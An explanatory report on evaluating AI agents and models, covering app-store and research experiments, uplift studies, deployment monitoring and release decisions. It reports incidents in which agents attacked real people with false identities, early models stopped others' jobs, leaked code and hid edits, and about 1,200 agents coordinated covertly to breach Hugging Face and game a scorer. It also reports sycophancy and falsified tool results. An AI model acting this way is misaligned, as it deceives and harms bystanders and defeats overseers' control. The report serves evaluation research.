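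The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a general-purpose scaffold called OpenClaw. It had a virtual Mac and email, Apple developer and code-hosting accounts. The researchers spent about eight hours and $50 on preparation, including two dry runs that stopped just before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit everything. Apple made its decision ten days later, and the app is now in the store.

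People had to step in five times. Four interventions had causes outside the agent. Apple requires a person for some steps, such as approving the release, and the scaffold crashed once. The fifth was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it couldn't find login details that the researchers had already given it, then found a stored access key and carried on without logging in. Kapoor and colleagues regard this as a failure to keep track of information during a long task, since the agent clearly knew how to use the key.

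The transcripts also revealed a problem that wasn't visible in the outcome. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form, choosing one reserved for use in fiction. It could have asked for a number, as it had asked about the login details. The researchers suspect their instructions contributed, because they had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable requests for help.

The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 paid for building and submitting the app and the rest for checking whether Apple had reached a decision. Partway through the wait, the agent began, unprompted, to hand these checks to subagents and keep shorter notes, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3. An evaluator who looked only at the total would greatly overestimate the cost of building and submitting apps, which is the part that matters to Apple. At $25 each, a thousand simple apps would cost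 $25,000. The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them and advised app stores to prepare for spam.

Apple's approval is weak evidence of the app's quality. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its picture in the store has visible formatting errors. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the experiment didn't test whether the agent could respond to a rejection.

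### Larger programming jobs

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write a C compiler from scratch. This cost $20,000, 800 times as much as building and submitting the app. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the compiler could compile the Linux kernel and passed a large share of the standard tests. The agents were good at writing code systematically and correcting it against tests, but they struggled with complex optimisation and with subtle departures from the rules of the language.

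Enthusiasts said an agent had done months of expert work in days, while critics said a competent specialist would have written a better compiler. Both can be right, because the enthusiasts were comparing the compiler with what earlier agents could do, and the critics were comparing it with software that people rely on. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators state beforehand which ability they are measuring and what a success would imply.

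MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, makes large programming jobs easier to repeat and score. An agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, and a correct copy has to produce the same output. Claude Opus 4.6 recreated gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI guessed that this would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks.

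MirrorCode is closer to a benchmark than the app experiment, because a program can check the result. But few real jobs come with a finished, working copy of what the customer wants. The compiler job had a similar advantage, since the agents could use existing test suites to find what was still wrong. The app was much easier to program, but publishing it required a company's approval.

Other people can also change the result by trying to make an agent fail. Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude agent run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The first version lost money through poor planning and excessive discounts. A later version reported a profit each week, but journalists from the *Wall Street Journal* talked it into giving everything away. Sales figures alone would not have shown this weakness until a customer exploited it.

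### Can an agent do original research?

CRUX planned a new experiment every one to two months (Princeton, *Arvind Narayanan introduces CRUX, a platform to evaluate frontier AI capabilities*, 2026). The second, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the end of July. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two machine-learning papers that were not yet public, and the papers' authors graded what the agents wrote. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

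Shadow evaluation avoids problems with two older methods. Automatic scoring works only if success can be reduced to a metric chosen in advance. Blind peer review can handle open questions, but it is erratic. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent the same papers to two committees and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances. In a shadow evaluation, the graders have spent months working on the question, and the agent can't look up their answer.

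Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for the model, additional money for computing, and five days, which the researchers extended to six. They also fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were impossible to follow. The agents did the engineering without help, including hundreds of hours of work on rented processors. Both graders praised the literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting.

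The human graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with reasonable hypotheses, similar to the authors' first ideas, but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after 5. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human graders, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of reconsidering the design. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see the balance and had been told to spend it.

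The unspent money makes the failure harder to interpret. Kirgis and colleagues count it as poor judgment by the agents, which is fair if the aim is to see how they manage a project alone. An evaluator measuring the most these models can do would try to get them to spend the rest. The researchers tried one alternative setup, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, on one of the two questions. They saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused them.

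Two questions are a small sample, and the graders were not neutral, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and each had already chosen a different way to answer the question. This bias would matter more if the scores had been close to acceptance. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a separate evaluation of research agents, reached a similar conclusion. The agents it tested sometimes produced competitive solutions, but they did not consistently repeat their best behaviour, and real innovation was rare.

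These results are for models from mid-2026. When Kirgis and colleagues published them, they were already planning to repeat the experiment with Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 on a larger set of papers. METR later found that newer models had improved at designing AI evaluations, which is a reason to expect better results.

### How much can one run show?

Open-world evaluations often consist of a single run. If that run succeeds, the agent's true success rate could still be as low as 5%, at the 95% confidence level. Kapoor and colleagues accept this, but reply that the purpose is to show what an agent can do under good conditions, because something possible today at high cost may soon be common. A 5% success rate at $25 an attempt would matter to Apple, though not to someone who wants to publish one app without trouble. A single failure is much weaker evidence about what an agent can do than a single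 success, so the app experiment supports a firmer conclusion than the research experiment.

Evaluators also can't rank models with such small numbers, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents. Kapoor and colleagues say benchmarks remain better for comparisons. They recommend reporting costs alongside results, so that readers can judge whether a larger budget would have achieved more. Evaluators should also report success rates over repeated attempts when they can afford to. Dry runs help too, because a bug in the scaffold can ruin an evaluation that is run only once.

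If an agent succeeds after five human interventions, readers need to know how much the people contributed. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to record when, why and how they intervened. Readers can then use the record to challenge the researchers' classifications. For instance, the researchers treated the crash of OpenClaw as an infrastructure fault, but someone who regards the scaffold as part of the agent could count it as a second failure.

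They also recommend analysing and publishing the transcripts, so that outsiders can check the conclusions. Publication isn't always possible. In the research experiment, Kirgis and colleagues withheld one agent's detailed logs because the original paper was still secret, and that secrecy kept the test fair. Transcripts may also be too long for anyone to read, since long tasks can produce hundreds of millions of tokens. *Transect* (2026) presents software meant to help a reviewer see how the work unfolded, where the agent used its computing budget and how the subagents coordinated, and applies it to a run from the research experiment.

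The hardest objection to answer is that the internet changes. An agent that repeats the app experiment next year may find a description of the first attempt online, so a better result wouldn't necessarily mean a better agent. Shadow evaluations avoid this by using new unpublished questions each time, but the questions may differ in difficulty. Kapoor and colleagues concede that they cannot fully solve the problem. They accept less standardisation in exchange for tasks closer to real work.

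Their remaining recommendation is to monitor agents while they run, because reading the transcript afterwards can't stop an action. For example, in AI Village, a project in which several agents pursue shared goals online, agents tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails.

### Measuring how much a model helps people

A model that can't finish a job alone may still make a person much better at it. An uplift study measures this by comparing people who work with the model to people who work without it. Ideally, researchers assign people to the groups at random, because those who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated.

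The size of the uplift depends on the comparison group. Suppose people with only an internet connection score 30 points on a task, people with last year's model score 45, and people with the new model score 50. The new model raises scores by 67% over the internet alone but by only 11% over its predecessor. The first figure helps estimate the total effect of AI, and the second helps a developer decide whether a new release changes much.

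Researchers also have to choose what to measure. Time is simple to record, but people may finish faster by doing worse work. Expert grading measures quality, but it is slow and graders disagree. For dangerous subjects, researchers usually can't let people carry out the whole task, so they grade a written plan or test people on a harmless part of it.

These studies take much longer than running a benchmark, partly because they need so many people. Suppose that 30% of people complete a task without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 50%, at the usual significance level, a study needs about 90 people in each group. To detect an increase to 40%, it needs about 350 in each group. If each of those 700 people works for two days, the study requires about 1,400 days of work, plus grading. Researchers must also recruit suitable people, obtain ethical approval and teach participants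 to use the tools.

By the time outside researchers publish a study, the model they tested may be out of date. A developer can start earlier because it has the model before release, but it must then delay the launch or test an unfinished version.

In one of the biology uplift trials in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, people with scientific training used the model to help write plans for a difficult laboratory task, and specialists checked the plans for errors serious enough to make the work fail. The plans had fewer such errors than those written with earlier Claude models, but every plan had at least one. This is stronger evidence of progress over the earlier models than of how real laboratory work would go, because a person in a laboratory also needs practical skill and may notice and correct a mistake in the plan.

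### Asking the staff

A developer can get answers faster by surveying its own employees. For the same system card, Anthropic asked 18 of its staff whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would have fallen if it had discussed the answers with the respondents, as happened with the previous model.

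Staff also estimated that the model made them about four times as productive on average. Anthropic did not take this to mean that its research was advancing four times as fast. Employees may use the extra capacity for less valuable work, and some steps, such as waiting for a large training run, don't get shorter.

Employees see a model succeed and fail on work they know well, which benchmarks can't offer. But they have no comparison group and may misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to reduce their time by 24%. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

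The slowdown result is out of date, since the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their error in assessing themselves is more relevant today, though other estimates aren't necessarily too high by the same amount. A fourfold gain would be much easier to notice than a 20% gain.

METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Ten programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new participants, the reduction was about 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither group's result rules out no effect.

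METR considered the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If AI halves the time on half of all tasks and makes no difference to the rest, a trial will find no benefit if people hold back the tasks that AI speeds up. Lower pay than in the first trial may also have changed who took part. Time had also become harder to measure because some programmers left several agents working while they did something else.

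METR therefore decided to change the design. Studies of other occupations are likely to face the same problem, because the more useful a tool becomes, the harder it is to find people who will work normally without it. Researchers can instead compare a new model with an older one, since participants may be more willing to use an older model than to work without AI. This comparison measures the effect of the upgrade but not the total effect of AI.

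### When a test reaches bystanders

In July 2026, a model under test at AISI took action against people who, unlike participants in an uplift study, did not know they were part of a study. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking evaluation that ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and given the agents internet access so that they would have the same resources as a capable human attacker.

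In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence that the actions caused real harm, but says in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

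Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks they were pursuing the difficult task they had been given. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve within the rules, but this can't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone because it hadn't seen a need to with earlier models.

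Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). This is not a reliable estimate of the rate elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online. AISI had also switched off filters that are part of the products the public uses.

*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and resumed most of its work at the end of September. AISI now restricts which parts of the internet an agent can reach and requires staff to justify any access. It also reviews the design of each test, including whether an agent can solve the task in the intended way. Restrictions can make a test less realistic and hide something a real attacker could do, but evaluators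 can reduce this problem by putting copies of the necessary tools and websites inside the test network.

They also have to check that the isolation works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests from an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

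These cases also show the limits of looking for trouble afterwards. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which happened in January but was not discovered until August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. AISI reacted much faster, stopping its evaluation within an hour of the alarm on 28 July, but the agents' unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. The alarm came from general security monitoring, and AISI has since added monitoring that can block an action during a test.

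Evaluators can't rely on the model to recognise who is real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated repeats of the AISI test, Mythos 5 often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar behaviour. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

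Consent is a problem even when an agent behaves well. Apple's reviewers spent time on the CRUX app, and although Apple was warned before publication, it had not agreed to the test beforehand. An evaluator can ask a platform to agree in advance, or pay volunteers to play the outsiders in a closed copy of the platform. Volunteers who expect an attack may be harder to fool than an unsuspecting maintainer, so the test could understate the danger. Researchers who study email fraud have the same problem, and they can ask people to agree to a test at an unannounced time in the following months.

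## What goes unseen when a model is used in new ways?

A model that has passed its tests can still cause problems when people use it in ways the testers didn't try. Most tests give a model one question or one job in a closed environment, score the result and start over. After release, people talk to the model for weeks, leave it working for hours, connect it to their own accounts and run many copies at once. Each of these uses breaks an assumption behind the tests.

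### Conversations and the GPT-4o update

Evaluators who test a model with single questions assume they can judge each answer on its own. In a conversation, an answer depends on what came before it, and the effects of many answers can add up. For example, thirty encouraging replies about a rash plan may persuade someone to go through with it, even if one such reply would do no harm.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users excessively. Developers call this sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also confirmed users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

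OpenAI had checked the update in four ways. Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered mathematics, programming, chat quality and personality. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. Experienced staff talked with the model to check that it behaved as intended. A small number of users also tried it in an A/B test, in which a developer gives different versions to different people and compares their ratings and usage.

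The offline results generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI relied on the good results and released the new version despite the testers' unease.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A larger trial with the same measures would have had the same flaw. This preference for flattery probably also helped cause the problem, because the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. That change and the others in the update had each looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

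The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a flaw that lasted a few days could reach far more people than the trial had.

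OpenAI also wrote that many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery does more damage in an answer about a marriage than in one about a spreadsheet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models already had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI therefore knew that it did not want sycophancy, but it did not measure it before launching the update.

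Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the only evidence was its testers' impressions. It also said it would announce small updates, explain their known limitations and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model early.

OpenAI has clearly kept the promise to measure sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives an offline sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, a drop of 64%. In early trials on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common with free users and 75% less common with paying users, so the offline test predicted the direction and rough size of the change. But OpenAI had used a sycophancy score to train GPT-5, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the grader. If the same grader judged the live traffic,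 that would partly explain why the two results agree.

In October 2025, OpenAI added test sets, including one for emotional reliance on the model. It had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that 65–80% fewer responses fell short of the behavior it wanted.

Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps its promise to block launches. Published scores don't show what result would stop a release, and the public might never learn of a launch that OpenAI cancelled. It is also hard to hold OpenAI to its promise of early trials, because that promise covered only "some cases".

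### Work that people hand over

If someone reads each answer before acting on it, most mistakes do little harm. Tests that score one step at a time rely on this check. An agent that works for hours may take hundreds of actions before anyone checks its work, and small risks add up. If each action has a 0.1% chance of doing serious damage, an agent that takes 200 actions has an 18% chance of doing it at least once.

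Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how much freedom people give agents. The researchers studied sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which they could follow from start to finish. They also studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Claude. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending a message. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the data themselves, so they had Claude classify it.

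A turn in Claude Code runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. But between the autumn of 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

This increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic therefore thinks better models can't be the only cause, and that users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks. Models could already work more independently than people let them, so unsupervised work could grow without a new release.

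Experienced users give agents more autonomy but also interrupt them more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That fits the data, although experienced users may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks. A test in which a person approves every action no longer represents the way many experienced users work.

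The agent provides some of the oversight itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. The study doesn't show whether it stopped at the right moments.

Among the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way. The share was 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. All three figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 in this sample. Some of the riskiest-looking actions were probably tests, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from real use.

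### Access to real accounts

When a model moves from a sealed test environment to a real account, a mistake can delete someone's data or publish a secret instead of lowering the model's score. The evaluator can no longer assume that everything can be reset afterwards.

Anthropic's experience with Claude Mythos Preview shows how hard it is to foresee mistakes when a model is used in new ways. The company's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that it used the model more autonomously than any earlier one. Before allowing this, Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours while staff looked for signs that the model might act against the company. They ran about a dozen kinds of test, found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

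Over the following weeks, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents. A researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped every similar job on the server, including other users' jobs, despite warnings to be careful. Another early version published internal code on a public website against the user's wishes. A few times, early versions tried to hide what they had done, for example by keeping unauthorised edits out of a project's change history.

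Anthropic concluded that the model had been recklessly trying to finish the tasks people gave it and was not pursuing hidden aims of its own. Anthropic changed the training several times in response. Nearly all the incidents involved early versions. Anthropic saw no equally severe incidents with the final version, though that version still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake.

Anthropic's monitoring detected attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. Even at these upper limits, evaluators would need about 30,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing one attempt to get around a restriction, and about 1.5 million to have the same chance of seeing one clear case of dishonesty. They would also need to test under the right conditions. The worst behaviour occurred in long sessions on computers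 connected to a network, which Anthropic struggled to imitate in its automated tests.

Every version of Mythos Preview looked safer than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of how a model is inclined to act. Anthropic still thinks Mythos Preview probably posed more risk than any model it had released before, because it was more capable and people trusted it with more. If a new model causes half as many accidents per risky action but people let it take four times as many risky actions, the number of accidents doubles, even though a test that measures only the rate per action would show an improvement.

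### Many agents at once

Evaluators who run the same test a thousand times usually treat the runs as independent. This assumption failed in July 2026 in an OpenAI evaluation that ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate. In less than a week, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The main model involved was an internal research model, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to the same report.

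Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. They expected the program to check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

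Testing one agent at a time could not have shown how the agents would influence each other. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined in. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others. OpenAI describes one agent that held back from an unauthorised action until another agent, which had no authority to approve it, told it to go ahead. Other agents refused to take part, and some objected to particular tactics.

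Some agents also put their own tasks at risk, or ended their runs early, to get information for the group. An evaluator scoring each run separately would have recorded these runs as ordinary failures. One agent coordinated much of the work, and while it was active it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board.

Communication also makes rare abilities matter more. Suppose an agent working alone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way around its restrictions. An evaluator who ran 100 separate tests would have a 90% chance of never seeing it. Among 1,200 agents, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds a way, and if the agents can communicate, the others can use it too.

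METR's evidence has limits. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions, but OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover and could redact non-public information. The investigators spent six days at the company and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had falsified tool results. The falsifications METR found were small trials and easy to spot, but it might have missed more careful ones.

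OpenAI staff had seen parts of the problem earlier. One team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm that responders traced to the message board, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. The people in charge of the response didn't know about the message board, and the agents soon set up another.

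The incident doesn't indicate how often such behaviour would occur in OpenAI's products, because the evaluation ran without many of the safeguards in customers' versions. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a factor of 100. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

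### Limited pilots

To find problems that tests miss, a developer can let a small group use the model for real work and monitor what happens. During the internal pilot of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found behaviour that the 24-hour check had missed, early enough to change the training. Restricting access to a few people had made the check safer but also reduced the variety of situations they could try.

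A small pilot with outside partners produced no reports of serious incidents, but this is weak reassurance because a pilot that small can easily miss rare failures. Outside users also report only the problems they notice, whereas Anthropic searched its internal transcripts automatically.

Pilots are better for finding new kinds of failure than for estimating how common they will be. A developer's staff have different tasks and access from the public. OpenAI's trial of GPT-4o did involve ordinary users, but OpenAI still drew the wrong conclusion because it used the wrong measures. Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the general public, so its pilot can't show how well such results carry over to public use.

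### Replaying past conversations

A developer with millions of users can test a new model on what those users asked the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. They used only conversations from users who had allowed it, and removed identifying details first.

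The method has four steps:

1. Choose a random point in a past conversation and delete everything after the user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use an AI grader to count the known kinds.
4. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the rates.

Replay correctly predicted whether the rate of a kind of misbehaviour would rise or fall in 84% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older tests use prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and they cover only forbidden content, such as sexual material. On that narrower set, replay was right 92% of the time and the older tests 54%, which is close to chance.

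The predicted and actual rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are probably always much more common than others, and a forecast can achieve a high correlation just by getting that order right. A harder test is to compare replay with a forecast that every rate will stay as it was under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the table shows in how many categories replay came closer to the actual rate than each alternative:

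| Replay compared with | All categories | Rate changed by 1.5× or more | Rate changed by less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older tests | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| Previous model's rate | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

Overall, replay did no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was more useful when something did change, which is when a developer most needs a warning. But the developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change.

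The largest error Williams and colleagues made was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute this to differences between their test set-up and the real ChatGPT, and estimate that without those differences the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Replay was better at finding the behaviour than at predicting its rate. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later search of replayed conversations showed that the method would have caught it before release.

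Realism also makes models much less likely to recognise a replay as a test. But the new model writes only one reply, following earlier ones from the old model. A more flattering model might have taken the conversation in a different direction ten messages earlier. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates, though they were forecasting rates of misbehaviour, not the effects of long conversations on users.

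Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and services that have since changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model could consult a copy of the code, the original run, past tool responses and read-only network services, an AI judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these resources, the judge made that mistake 11.6% of the time.

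A convincing simulation may still miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview included a replay of a week of real prompts from its own programmers but didn't reveal the worst problems. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Old conversations also can't include uses that people haven't invented yet.

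Outsiders can replay public conversations to predict how often a model will misbehave, but these predictions are less accurate than ones based on recent private data. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They were right 64% of the time when predicting which of two models would misbehave more. Their estimated rates of misbehavior were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for the private data.

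### Simulated customers

Unlike recorded users, simulated users can respond to what the new model writes. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the financial company Nubank tests its customer-service agents this way. One program plays customers with different problems and styles, and simulated tools return made-up results, so the agent never touches a real account.

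Researchers compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four released versions of an agent that handled card deliveries. Versions that failed more often in simulation also tended to fail more often with customers. But with only four versions, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24.

Nubank then used the simulator to choose which agents to try on customers. A new agent improved with the simulator resolved 4.9 percentage points more cases without human help than its predecessor, and its customer satisfaction score was 36.69 points higher, on a scale from −100 to 100. The new agent also handled more kinds of request, so not all of the gain came from using the simulator. Later, Nubank screened 29 configurations of open-weight models, which are cheaper to adapt, in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The winning configuration resolved another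 8.82 percentage points of cases without human help, with no significant change in satisfaction.

These results show that the simulator can find good candidates, but not how often it rejects good ones, because the rejected agents never served real customers. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the simulator. Requests about bank cards are also easier to simulate than the uses people will find for a general chatbot.

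### Tests with groups of agents

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began building training environments in which agents have to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from other agents. It believes the agents' unsanctioned communication came from earlier training that taught them to work together, so a developer can't assume that agents taught to cooperate will do so only in the ways it intended. OpenAI doesn't report how well tests of groups of agents predict what agents do after release.

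A test could give ten agents separate tasks and one shared file, add an agent that proposes something forbidden, and count how many join in. Repeating it with 100 agents and then 1,000 would show whether agents in larger groups are more likely to join in. Agents that influence one another don't provide independent results, so evaluators would need to test many separate groups. For the same reason, the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face are closer to one observation than to 700.

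### Analysing how people use the model

Once a model is in use, a developer can study real behaviour without staff reading private conversations. In its autonomy study, Anthropic used Claude to classify the data and group similar actions, and left out any group with too few actions or customers. It has since applied a privacy-preserving analysis to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

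Usage data describe the recent past more reliably than they predict the future. The longest Claude Code turns nearly doubled in length over three months, then became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that the new users, along with people returning from holiday projects to ordinary work, changed the mix of tasks.

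The analysis is also weakest where new uses begin. In customers' own software, Anthropic could examine single actions but couldn't reliably link them into sessions, so it might see many harmless actions without seeing what they accomplished together. The rule that protects privacy by leaving out small groups also hides anything only a few customers are doing.

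## How should a model be released when tests cannot rule out serious harm?

When a developer can't rule out serious harm from a model, it can add safeguards that may turn out to be unnecessary, limit access, pass risky requests to a weaker model, or delay the release. Anthropic and OpenAI have used the first three since 2025. The right choice depends on how likely harm is, how bad it would be, and how well the safeguards work.

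### What a saturated test still tells a developer

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous, meaning that it could seriously help someone cause a catastrophe. A test flags 99% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. If it flags the new model, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is dangerous:

P(dangerous | flag) = (0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 0.35

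The flag more than triples the developer's estimate. Without a flag, the estimate would fall to about 0.14%, the kind of reassurance a rule-out evaluation should give.

Over time, harmless models also get better at the tasks in the test. Once it flags 95% of them, the calculation becomes

P(dangerous | flag) = (0.10 × 0.99) / (0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10

A flag now barely changes the estimate. A clean result would still lower it to about 2%, but fewer than one model in twenty would get one. The developer could have raised the score that triggers a flag when models scored lower, but it can't once nearly every model scores close to 100%.

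A saturated test can lead a developer to restrict harmless models or release dangerous ones. If the developer restricts every model with more than a 5% chance of being dangerous, it will restrict 95% of harmless models using the saturated test, compared with 20% using the working test. If it raises the limit to 20%, it will restrict none of the dangerous models using the saturated test, compared with 99% using the working test.

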